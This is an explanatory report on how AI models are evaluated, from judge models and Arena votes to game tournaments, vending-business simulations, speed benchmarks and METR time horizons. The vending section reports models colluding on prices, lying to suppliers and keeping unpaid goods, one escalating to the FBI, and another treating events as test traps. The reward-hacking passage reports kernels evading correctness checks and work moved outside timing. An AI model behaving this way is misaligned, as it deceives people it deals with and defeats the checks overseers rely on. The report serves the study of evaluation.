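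AI judges may be weaker than the models they judge and may favour their own company's style. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested whether a weak judge can still rank models correctly, using five benchmarks that have answer keys. They removed the multiple-choice options, had a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, pick the better of two answers without seeing the key, and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by accuracy. On four of the benchmarks the two rankings nearly matched, with rank correlations above 0.9 and 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order.

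The fifth benchmark, SimpleQA, consists of short factual questions. On this benchmark, pairwise judging put 20% of the pairs in the wrong order, compared with 38% when the same judge marked each answer right or wrong separately. A judge that often can't tell whether an answer is correct can still be useful for ranking, because it only has to favour the better model slightly over thousands of comparisons. Correcting for answer style and for the judge's preference for its own model family made little difference to the order.

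This is the best evidence that ratings without an answer key measure something real. However, the benchmarks have short answers that are either right or wrong, while a 30-page report can have an excellent layout but get one important figure wrong. Remeli and Hardt also included only models whose accuracy differed by at least one percentage point. They found that this selection had little effect on the correlations, but a high correlation across 10 to 27 models of very different strength doesn't show that a judge can rank the best few.

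### What happens when both answers look good

In almost 60% of Remeli and Hardt's comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the winner. The more accurate model still tended to win these comparisons. One trivial cause was that the judge preferred answers that repeated themselves after the final result. This preference happened to favour the better models in their data, but it might favour worse ones elsewhere.

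When human voters can't check an answer, they also have to judge it by something other than its accuracy. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and so competes with Arena, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters reward confident, well-formatted answers over correct ones. Its main example is a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it says Meta tuned for the leaderboard. That version answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues had found that Arena's voters agreed well with experts. Surge AI's figure rests on its own staff's judgement, so it doesn't settle whether voters are reliable. But checking answers has probably become harder since 2024, because stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes.

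Suppose voters can see a real difference on only a share *d* of requests, and choose at random on the rest. If the better model wins a share *p* of the contests where the difference is visible, its overall share of wins is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + d\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

A model that would win 75% of contests before a perfect judge has a true lead of 191 points. If voters can see the difference on only a fifth of requests and guess on the rest, it wins 55%, and its measured lead shrinks to 35 points. Even if it won every contest where voters could see the difference, it would win only 60% overall, a lead of 70 points. The rating scale has no maximum, but with these voters and requests, no model could lead this rival by more than 70 points. The result is the same if voters choose "tie" instead of guessing, because a tie counts as half a win.

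The November rankings look like this. IT之家 reports both the text ranking and one for front-end development, in which voters compare working web pages.

| Ranking | 1st place | 10th place | 30th place | Contests 1st would win against 30th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1,527 | 1,501 | 1,482 | 56% |
| Front-end development | 1,824 | 1,743 | 1,638 | 74% |

Five Anthropic models, from Claude Opus 4.6 to the much newer Claude Fable 5.2, are within three points of one another in the text ranking. There are enough votes to rule out big differences in how much voters like them. In the front-end development ranking, Fable 5.2 is first and Opus 4.6 isn't in the top ten. So the models differ in ability, but ordinary chat requests no longer reveal the difference, just as an easy fixed test set wouldn't.

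Collecting more votes reduces random error, so with enough votes even a ten-point lead becomes statistically significant, but it doesn't reduce bias. A bias that moves 1.5% of contests from one model to the other changes the gap between them by about ten points. When the true differences between models were hundreds of points, voters' preference for bold text hardly mattered, but if left uncorrected it could now decide the order of the top ten.

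Harder requests and measures other than votes restore some of the ability to tell models apart. In June 2026 Arena added a ranking of models on longer tasks that involve tools, based on signs such as whether people download the resulting files or have to correct the model. In November, Fable 5.2 led that ranking with 27.4%, and the second-place model scored 19.1%.

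## What do games and challenges set by rival models measure?

A game doesn't need an answer key or a judge, because its rules determine who won. It also gets harder as models improve, because each new model has to beat the best current ones, so nobody has to write new questions. When Google's competition platform Kaggle launched Game Arena, a site where language models play one another, an announcement quoted in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* called it an "objective & evergreen benchmark".

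### Chess, poker and Werewolf

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results in three games for leading models of February 2026. A model receives each position as text and replies with a move, without a chess engine or any other tool. The launch exhibition was a knockout tournament, but the ranking comes from matches between every pair of models, as Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains.

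In chess, each pair of models plays 40 games. Each model receives the position and the moves so far, but has to work out which moves are legal. It loses the game after four illegal attempts at a move. The ratings come from a Bradley–Terry fit, with the lowest-rated model set at zero.

In poker, luck can hide a difference in skill, so each pair plays 20,000 hands of two-player Texas Hold'em. The organisers deal every sequence of 100 hands twice, and the players swap seats and cards the second time. Each player sees its opponent's cards after every hand, so it can learn the opponent's habits. The score is the number of big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) won per 100 hands.

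Werewolf is a game of deception for eight players. Two are secretly werewolves, who pick a victim every night. By day, the others try to identify the werewolves in debate and vote them out. Two villagers have special roles: the Seer learns another player's role each night, and the Doctor can protect someone. Some roles win more often than others, so the rating compares models role by role.

| Model | Chess rating | Poker (big blinds per 100 hands) | Werewolf (place among eight models) |
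|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,325 | −15.2 | 1st |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,297 | +5.5 | 2nd |
| o3 | 1,009 | +29.7 | did not play |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 | 3rd |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 | 7th |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | 8th |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 | 4th |

Chess and poker rank the models very differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.16 across the ten models that played both. Luck doesn't explain this, since the 95% confidence intervals in poker for GPT-5.2 (40 to 54) and Gemini 3 Pro (−19 to −11) are far apart. Gemini 3 Pro probably lost money by playing too cautiously. When it posted the big blind and its opponent raised, it folded 44% of the time, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2.

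The scores also depend on details of the format. Grok 4 came third in poker by chips won, although it won a majority of matches against only three of its nine opponents. Much of its profit came from a few lopsided pairings. In chess, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually needed more than five retries a game after illegal moves, mostly after the opening. A low chess rating may therefore mean a model loses track of the pieces, even if it plans well.

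Using many games makes the result depend less on the quirks of any one of them. *TextArena* (2025) has at least 57 text games for one, two or more players. It rated 283 models, with human players as a baseline, using TrueSkill, a rating system that can handle teams. *ZeroSumEval* (2025) is another suite based on competition between models. Someone still has to decide which games to include and how much each should count.

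### Programs that compete over several rounds

Models can also compete through programs they write. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), eight models wrote programs for six games, including poker, tank combat and a survival game with snakes. A tournament between two models lasts 15 rounds. In each round, each model has up to 30 turns to edit its program before the two programs compete. The model gets the logs of the contest but can't see its rival's code, and the only notes it has from earlier rounds are those it wrote in its files.

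Over 1,680 tournaments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall rating (1,389), just ahead of GPT-5 (1,360) and o3 (1,343). No model led in every game, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came fourth in poker. After losing a round, it won the next one less than a third of the time, compared with 71% of rounds overall. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to adapt. But a model loses more rounds to strong opponents than to weak ones, so part of the drop would appear even if it adapted well.

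Ratings among models don't measure how good the best one is, so Yang and colleagues had models climb two ladders of 58 and 264 human-written programs. No model reached the top of either, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost every round to an expert's program. Because the human programs don't change, later models can be compared with earlier ones. But the ladders also reintroduce a maximum score, which a model reaches by beating the best program.

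### Puzzles that models set for each other

People design the games in all these contests. In other contests, the models also write the problems. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) recounts a similar contest from 1535, in which the mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior set each other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's.

Henniger and Poesia (2026), in *The Token Games*, built a version that a computer can referee. A puzzle is a short program that takes an input and returns true or false, and solving it means finding an input for which it returns true. A round has four steps:

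1. The setter writes a puzzle and a solution to it.
2. A computer runs the puzzle on the setter's solution. If the result isn't true, the solver gets a point and the round ends.
3. Otherwise, the solver sees the puzzle, but not the setter's solution or reasoning, and submits an answer.
4. The computer runs the puzzle on that answer. If the result is true, the round is a draw. If not, the setter gets a point.

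The models then swap roles, and the one with more points after 14 rounds wins the duel. Any input that works counts, even if it differs from the setter's.

The setter has to prove that it can solve its own puzzle. Without that proof, it could win every round by setting a program that always returns false, or it could ask for a counterexample to an open conjecture, which may not exist.

This rule catches many faults. In a tournament of 18 models, 28% of the 12,852 puzzles failed because the setter's own solution was wrong. In one, GPT-5.5 had reproduced a 64-digit constant from memory with one digit wrong. Opponents solved another 56%, so setters won only 16% of rounds.

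The best models solve puzzles almost perfectly but differ widely in how well they set them. GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the valid puzzles it faced and won 60% of its rounds as setter, while GPT-5.5 solved 98% and won 38%. A contest in solving alone would have been close to saturated. The tournament cost about $2,350.

Mathematics problems with a final answer are harder to check, because the setter's answer may be wrong. In MathDuels, 19 models wrote 30 problems each and attempted the other models' problems. If any solver's answer differed from the setter's, GPT-5.4 checked whether the problem had a single well-defined solution and which proposed answer was correct. This check removed 11 of the 570 problems.

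An item response model then rates the solvers, and a setter's rating is the average estimated difficulty of its problems. If a setter answered its own problem incorrectly, that problem counts for no more than the average of the problems it answered correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the highest-rated setter and GPT-5.4 the highest-rated solver.

GPT-5.4 was thus both a contestant and the checker. Xu and colleagues repeated the check on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, another contestant, which made the same exclusion decision 97.5% of the time, so favouritism is unlikely to matter much. However, the check doesn't run if every solver gives the same wrong answer as the setter, and it becomes unreliable when a problem is too hard for the checker. The range of ability such a contest can measure therefore depends on the checker's ability as well as the setters'.

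*LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) checks questions before anyone answers them. Three models that aren't competing must all accept the question and its reference answer, and the setter loses a point for each rejected question. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91% of questions correctly, but the judges rejected 30% of the questions it wrote. For programming problems, *AutoCode* (2025) has a model write a reference solution and a slower brute-force one, and filters out faulty problems by comparing the two on test cases.

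Setters in LivingArena can also see which earlier questions their opponent got wrong. A model that had failed a setter's question in one field failed 31% of that setter's later questions in the same field, compared with 7% for a model that hadn't. For questions from other setters, the rates were 18% and 4%. This is good evidence that the contest finds lasting weaknesses and not just odd questions.

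### Knowledge that only the setter has

A working solution proves that a puzzle is solvable, but not that anyone else could find the solution by reasoning. For example, a setter could make up a password, run it through a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and ask rivals to find an input that produces the same result. The setter's password would pass the check, but even a far more able rival could only guess.

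The strongest setters in The Token Games often set puzzles of roughly this kind. Henniger and Poesia used a small model to label the puzzles by topic, and it marked 48% of GPT-5.4's as involving hashing and 51% of GPT-5.5's as involving cryptography. Some of these puzzles were solvable, but they depended heavily on remembering obscure details. Claude Opus 4.7 solved one by recalling a number from the first block of Bitcoin transactions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved another by recognising a password from a published technical example.

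Henniger and Poesia also had each setter attempt its valid puzzles again without its notes. GPT-5.4 could solve 77% of its puzzles that opponents had failed to solve, and GPT-5.5 could solve 93%. If only the puzzles that setters could solve again counted, GPT-5.4 would still be the better setter, winning 46% of its rounds to GPT-5.5's 36%. This test doesn't rule out private knowledge, because a model that has to make up a password may choose the same one twice, so it might solve its own puzzle again when no rival could.

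LivingArena discourages setters from repeating a trick that works. In the first eight of ten rounds, a setter's third success against the same opponent in the same field earns half a point, and each later success earns a fifth of a point.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

All these contests must turn results into a ranking, which can be impossible when the results are intransitive, meaning that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three Go programs. Two are versions of AlphaGo, one with a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other with a policy network, which suggests moves. The third is Zen.

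| Contest | Games won by the first program | Prediction from Elo ratings |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% |
| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% |

Each of the three programs usually beats one of the others and loses to the other. Elo can only rank them in a single order, and its ratings predict the wrong winner in two of the three contests.

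Intransitivity also makes a model's rating depend on which other models take part. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. All three have the same average result. If a second copy of C is entered, B has two opponents it usually beats and A has two that usually beat it. B now has the best average and A the worst, although no model plays differently.

Balduzzi and colleagues' remedy, *Nash averaging*, chooses the weight of each opponent by means of an imaginary game. Two people each secretly pick one of the players, and the person whose player wins the match wins the game. Always picking A would be a mistake, because the other person could pick C. The best plan is to pick A, B and C a third of the time each, since no choice beats that plan on average. This is a Nash equilibrium, and a player's score is its average result against it:

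$$n_i = \sum_j p_j A_{ij}$$

Here *p<sub>j</sub>* is the probability of picking player *j*, and *A<sub>ij</sub>* is the logarithm of the odds that *i* beats *j*. If several equilibria exist, the method uses the one that spreads the probability most evenly. With a second copy of C, each copy has a probability of a sixth instead of a third, and every player's score stays at zero.

For the Go programs, a 100% win rate has infinite odds, so using each program's win rate minus 50% is simpler. The equilibrium then assigns a probability of 62.5% to AlphaGo with the value network, 25% to Zen and 12.5% to AlphaGo with the policy network. All three programs tie, whereas Elo ranked the policy-network version first.

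If one player beats everyone, the equilibrium consists of that player alone, so Nash averaging counts only results against that player. A small change in the data can also shift the equilibrium abruptly. The method works for tasks as well as opponents, but *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that a score may then depend on only a few tasks, and that users can't give important tasks more weight. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that extensions to games with more than two players don't always remain insensitive to copies.

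Cycles may be less of a problem among the best players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that many games are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents the number of cycles among players of that strength. Cycles should therefore be common among middling players and rare at the top. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found this shape in records of online games between people, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

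The eight models that played Werewolf formed no cycles across all 31,472 games. But when Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues took random samples of 1,000 games, they found about two cycles per sample. A cycle in a small tournament may therefore be noise.

### Can a contest saturate?

Ratings have no maximum, but many games have a best way to play. Two perfect players always draw at tic-tac-toe or checkers, and no stronger opponent exists who could reveal a difference between them.

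A game can lose most of its ability to measure differences in skill before that point if strong players usually draw. Suppose 90% of games end in a draw and the better player wins the rest. If a draw counts as half a win, the better player scores 55%, a lead of only 35 Elo points. If 98% of games end in a draw, the lead is seven points.

Language models are still far from this limit in chess, where specialised programs are much stronger. Contests in which models set problems for each other are closer to it. In MathDuels, 39% of the problems didn't help to rank the solvers because every solver got them right. New setters can restore some of the difficulty. Of the problems set by the two newest models, 27.6% were too hard for at least one of the three best earlier solvers, compared with 8.0% of the problems set by other models. This is the most direct evidence that abler models set harder problems,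 but it comes from only two models.

Some of the difficulty also comes from the organisers' instructions. In a test, asking the four strongest setters to plan their problems and then make them harder raised the solvers' error rate from 5% to 25%.

A dominant strategy can also spoil a game. In pilot tests of Werewolf, the Seer could reveal its role immediately and have the Doctor protect it every night. With Gemini 3 Pro playing all eight seats, the villagers won 73% of games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues lowered that to 57% by changing several rules. Such changes keep a game useful, but results from before and after aren't comparable.

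A contest can also keep separating models while measuring little beyond skill at that contest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in CodeClash and GPT-5 mini came fifth, but based on their Game Arena chess ratings, GPT-5 mini would be expected to score 87% against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The Token Games agrees better with other tests. Its ratings have a rank correlation of 0.69 with Humanity's Last Exam and 0.84 with ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. But the models range from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, and almost any reasonable test would rank models that far apart in a similar order. Among the top five, the correlation with Humanity's Last Exam is only 0.1, though five models are too few for a reliable estimate. GPT-5.4 leads GPT-5.5 by 301 points, while GPT-5.5 scores higher on four of the five other tests Henniger and Poesia used for comparison. GPT-5.4 probably leads more because it sets puzzles its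 rivals can't solve than because it has greater general ability.

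## What happens when the score is money earned, speed gained or progress in a simulated world?

A rating in chess or MathDuels depends on who else takes part. In environments scored by outcome, evaluators instead give a model a job and record how much it achieves. They don't need an opponent, a judge or an answer key, and the score has no set maximum.

Some of these evaluations place a model in a simulated world, where it makes hundreds or thousands of decisions that build on one another. The others give it an optimisation task, in which it writes a program or proposes a solution and a computer measures how fast or how good the result is.

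### One year with a vending machine

The best-known simulated world is a small vending business built by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which a model starts with $500 and one machine in San Francisco and pays a fee of $2 a day. It searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email and places orders. The goods arrive at a storage room, and the model moves them to the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. How much the simulated customers buy depends on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week.

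The model has to deal with some suppliers who quote absurd prices or switch the goods after agreeing a deal. Deliveries run late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A run lasts one simulated year, but ends early if the model fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. It takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the model writes 60 to 100 million tokens. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

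The original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) used a different scoring rule. It stopped each run after 2,000 messages and measured net worth, including unsold stock at its wholesale price. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's highest-scoring run, the model kept buying goods it didn't need. A different run was the only one of its five to end with more than $500 in cash. Counting only cash would therefore have changed which run looked best, and scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

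The table gives some results for the current version. The scores for Gemini 4 Carbon, which led in mid-November, and Claude Fable 5.2 come from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The scores for GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Average balance after one year |
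|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

Much of this order is uncertain. Andon Labs gives GPT-6 Astra a margin of ±$1,074, which is more than its distance from first place. Claude Opus 5 has a margin of ±$2,094 and Claude Opus 4.7 one of ±$1,181, so the $245 difference between them could easily be chance. The newer Opus 5.5 earned about $1,950 less than Opus 5, which could also be chance.

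### A few good runs can carry an average

Results vary this much because early mistakes carry over into later days. A model that misses its first delivery has nothing to sell, so it has less money for the next order. In the original tests, models often treated goods as delivered as soon as the delivery date came, tried to stock the machine too early, and then misread the error. After one such mistake, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. That model had the best average at the time, $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales.

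The average can also hide what usually happens. Gemini 1.5 Flash started with $500 and finished with an average net worth of $572, but only one of its five runs went well. The other four failed within days without selling anything.

Suppose model A ends four runs with $2,000 and a fifth with $30,000, while model B makes $6,000 every time. A has the higher arithmetic mean, $7,600. B has the higher median, $6,000 against $2,000, and the higher geometric mean (the fifth root of the five results multiplied together), $6,000 against about $3,440. The arithmetic mean suits someone who will run many such businesses and pool the profits, while the median and geometric mean suit someone who will run only one. Andon Labs lets readers switch its leaderboard between arithmetic and geometric means, but the geometric mean isn't useful if any run ends at or below zero.

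More runs would narrow the margins, but halving a margin takes four times as many. Andon Labs says each run, which simulates one year, costs $810 in API fees for GPT-6 Astra. Going from five runs to twenty would raise the cost for that model from about $4,000 to about $16,000. GPT-6 Sol costs $104 a run, so measuring it precisely is much cheaper.

### How much can one machine earn?

A bank balance has no maximum, but demand for drinks and crisps is limited. In the original version, GPT-4o chose each product's normal daily sales, reference price and elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price). The simulator then adjusted sales for the weather, the calendar and the variety on offer.

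A vending machine with twelve slots has a maximum income, although the leaderboard doesn't list it, because each product's profit is limited. For example, a drink might cost $1 wholesale and sell ten cans a day at a reference price of $2, with an elasticity of −2, so that a price 1% higher means 2% fewer sales. At $2, the daily profit is $10. At $2.50, sales halve and the profit is $7.50. At $1.50, sales rise by half, but the profit is again $7.50. No price earns more than $10 a day from this drink, or $3,650 a year. Better negotiation raises the limit, but even if the wholesaler gave the cans away, the best price would be $1.50 and the profit $22.50 a day.

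Nobody has published that maximum for the current version. As a rough guide, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. Gemini 4 Carbon made 26% of that. The record has risen by about $822 a month, and at that pace it would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000, so the test probably has plenty of room for higher scores. However, a linear projection is unreliable over five years, and a model that found a much better strategy could reach $63,000 at once.

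No one has reported a person earning the estimated sum, so it isn't a human baseline. The only person Backlund and Petersson tested had five hours and no preparation, and finished the original version with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average was 2.6 times as high. So models score far above a human beginner and far below an imagined expert on the same kind of test, and readers can't tell from the dollar amounts alone which comparison matters.

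A simple program can also serve as the reference point. *AutoVend* (2026) extends the problem to a network of machines that share a warehouse, where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five models tested did worse than a rule-based stock-control program.

Andon Labs has also begun to test models in the real economy, where no simulator limits demand. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up their own businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the first round, three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, so a model that spent nothing would have beaten it. At this low end of the scale, where every business fails, the ranking mostly rewards spending little, and a 77-hour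 trial may be too short for any business to succeed.

### Rivals, cartels and lies

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They compete for customers and can email one another, and each keeps its own profits. When GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 played four games together, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, down from $14,428 when it played alone. Opus 5.5 fell from $9,235 to $8,094 and Grok 4.7 from $10,537 to $7,930, so Opus narrowly beat Grok, which had scored higher when each played alone.

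Unlike chess players, who gain points only when an opponent loses them, vending machine owners can all earn more by agreeing to keep prices high. According to Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. A high balance in the Arena may therefore come from good management, weak rivals or collusion.

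Even without rivals, a model can raise its score by trading dishonestly. The instructions tell it that only its bank balance counts. Opus 5.5 once understated the prices it had paid by about 21% when it told a new supplier what its previous distributor charged. In another run, it claimed to have a discount that its existing supplier had refused, and the new supplier matched it. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for. GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned more than either, so a model doesn't need to deceive anyone to do well. Andon Labs reports such conduct alongside the balances because readers couldn't detect it from the balances alone.

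A model may also recognise the test. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the test's published design, including the elasticity, reference price and base sales assigned to each product. This is a form of contamination, although the model recalled the rules of the simulation rather than a list of answers. Recalling them doesn't seem to have helped. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and a customer's complaint as a possible test question, and it placed orders too small to earn the wholesale discounts. It also bargained poorly and so paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks caution explains only part of the poor result.

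### A factory that can keep growing

Factorio is a computer game in which players mine raw materials and build automated factories. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) turns it into a test for language models. The model writes a short Python program to place machines or inspect the map, then reads the output and writes the next program. In the open-ended version, the model's task is to build the largest factory it can.

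The main score adds up the value of everything the factory produces, and items with longer production chains are worth more. Output can grow exponentially because better machines help to build still better ones. Each new tier of research also requires about twice as much as the one before, starting from 1,000 units, so the tenth requires about 512,000. Hopkins and colleagues therefore compare models by orders of magnitude. Each model gets 5,000 steps and plays eight times, and its score is the median, so one unusually productive factory has little effect on it.

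In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a median score of 293,206 and Llama 3.3 70B had 54,998. They were much closer in the number of milestones they reached, such as producing a new type of item or completing a piece of research, with 28 for Claude and 26 for Llama. The two models had made almost the same range of things, but Claude had made far more of them. Claude was also the only model that consistently invested in research. Around step 3,000 it began to use electric mining drills, and its score rose from about 200,000 to 300,000.

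The game map is enormous and some of the game's research never runs out, but the benchmark is more limited. A run ends after 5,000 steps, and the 2025 version left out trains and delivery robots, which human players use for their largest factories. Hopkins and colleagues found these limits adequate for the models of the time, but a much stronger model would need more steps and the missing machines to show its full ability. The researchers also had no human baseline. They could outperform the models in the same amount of game time, but they weren't sure that a person could launch a rocket, the game's traditional goal, through the programming interface in a reasonable time.

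The same environment includes smaller tasks that do have a maximum score. The model gets all the parts it needs and must build a production line that reaches a set output, such as 16 plastic bars in 60 seconds of game time. The first version had 24 of these tasks, and Hopkins and colleagues later raised the number to 33. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 21.9% of its attempts at the original set. Results on these tasks are easier to interpret than a production score because each task tests whether the model can build a specific thing, but a model can saturate the set by completing every task.

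### Making a program faster

Optimisation tasks are shorter and easier to check. AlgoTune, from 2025, has 154 of them, such as compressing data or factorising a matrix. The model receives a description of the task, a working program built on standard software libraries, and a checker that tests whether an output is valid. It then edits the program, runs it, times it and tries again until it has spent a fixed budget. The evaluators time the fastest valid version on separate inputs and divide the original running time by the new one. Cutting the running time from 12 seconds to 4, for example, is a speedup of three. If the model breaks the program or makes it slower, the task counts as a speedup of one.

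Four other benchmarks from 2025 apply the idea to different work:

- KernelBench has 250 tasks in which a model writes kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics chips.
- The NanoGPT speedrun benchmark is based on a public competition to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. A model starts from one record-holding program and tries to achieve the next improvement that people made.
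- ALE-Bench takes 40 problems from AtCoder's contests in heuristic programming, such as planning deliveries or factory production.
- FrontierCS collects 156 problems in computer science whose best solutions are unknown but whose proposed solutions a program can score.

### Finding a hidden maximum

A speedup can be any positive number, but physics limits how fast a particular program can run. Suppose a program must read 6 GB of data from memory, and the chip can move 3 TB per second. Even if the calculations took no time at all, reading the data would take

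$$\frac{6\ \text{GB}}{3{,}000\ \text{GB per second}} = 0.002\ \text{seconds} = 2\ \text{ms}$$

Suppose a program takes 10 ms and no replacement can take less than 2 ms, so the largest possible speedup is 5×. Once a model gets the time down to 2.5 ms, a speedup of 4×, later models can improve on that speedup by at most a quarter. The task saturates like a percentage score, but readers can't tell from the reported "4×" that the limit is near.

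The limit depends on what the program is allowed to do. If it can store each number in half as many bytes, it has to read only 3 GB, so the minimum time falls to 1 ms and the maximum speedup rises to tenfold. Whether that is an improvement or a loss of quality depends on how much accuracy the task requires. The true maximum may also be lower than calculated, since real programs rarely use a chip's full memory speed.

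Many planning problems have no such simple calculation. A computer can easily add up the length of a delivery route through a thousand addresses, but there are far too many possible routes to try them all. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that no route is shorter than a certain length, which leaves a gap between that bound and the best route found. If new models stop improving on the record, the record may be optimal or the models may all be missing the same idea, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Akhtar and colleagues drew this distinction between saturation and stagnation for ordinary benchmarks.

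### Combining scores from different tasks

One task may be scored by route length in kilometres and another by profit in dollars, so adding the raw scores makes no sense. Even when tasks share a unit, the one with the largest numbers will dominate the total. Evaluators therefore convert each result into a ratio, a rank or a share of a known achievement.

Speedup ratios can still mislead, depending on how they are averaged. Suppose a model makes one program 100 times as fast and leaves nine others unchanged. The arithmetic mean of its speedups is 10.9, which makes its success look broad. The geometric mean is 1.6. AlgoTune uses the harmonic mean, which is 1.1. If all ten programs originally took equally long, the whole set would also run 1.1 times as fast. The harmonic mean keeps one lucky task from inflating the score, but it also gives a model little credit for a single exceptional discovery.

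KernelBench instead reports the share of tasks on which the model's program is correct and more than *p* times as fast as the standard version, so the score again has a maximum of 100%. Raising *p* makes the test harder again, but only up to the hidden limits. In the 6 GB example, no model could pass with *p* set at five.

Human results are the other common reference point. ALE-Bench calculates where a model's score would have ranked among the human entrants in the original contest. The NanoGPT benchmark measures how much of the time saved between two human records a model recovers. If one record took 10 minutes and the next took 8, a model that reaches 9 minutes has recovered half of the gain, and one that reaches 7 minutes scores 150%. Such numbers are easier to understand than a raw time, and they can go beyond the human result. But each depends on how good the people involved were, and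 a rank, like MathArena's percentiles, stops rising once a model beats every contestant.

### High scores for the wrong reasons

A model can also raise an outcome score in a way the designers didn't intend, which is called *reward hacking*. Speed tests are especially vulnerable because the fastest program is one that skips the work. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its AI system wrote kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard ones. Other programmers soon found that some of the results were false. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the test to avoid the check for correct answers, and the company then made its checks stricter. peralice (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Claude Fable 5.2 moved an unusual amount of work outside the timed part of a speed task.

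Simulated worlds can have flaws in more places, since a model could exploit either the game or the software that connects it to the game. Hopkins and colleagues saw no clear case of this in Factorio, although models occasionally managed to reset the game. They warned that this was weak reassurance, because they hadn't trained any model to maximise the score. Counting milestones is a partial safeguard, since a factory that exploits a pricing quirk might gain a huge production score without making anything new.

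The usual fixes for speed tests are to check the answers on fresh inputs, start each timing from a clean state so that a program can't reuse stored results, and time everything the program does. Known physical limits also help. If a program that must read 6 GB at a speed of at most 3 TB per second appears to finish in under 2 ms, either the timing is wrong or the program hasn't read all the data.

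## How is a model's ability expressed as hours of human work, and how far does that scale reach?

The evaluation group METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Readers can't tell from a dollar amount or a speedup how hard a task was, but most have some sense of what a person can do in two hours. A model's *time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which its predicted chance of success equals a stated level, usually 50%.

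### From a stopwatch to a curve

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. The suite includes 66 short software tasks, 157 tasks from the HCAST collection, and five research engineering problems from the RE-Bench collection.

METR first times people doing the tasks, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI models, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A program checks whether they succeeded. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes three people one, two and four hours counts as a two-hour task. *On the estimation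 and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) says people usually make about four attempts per task. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded.

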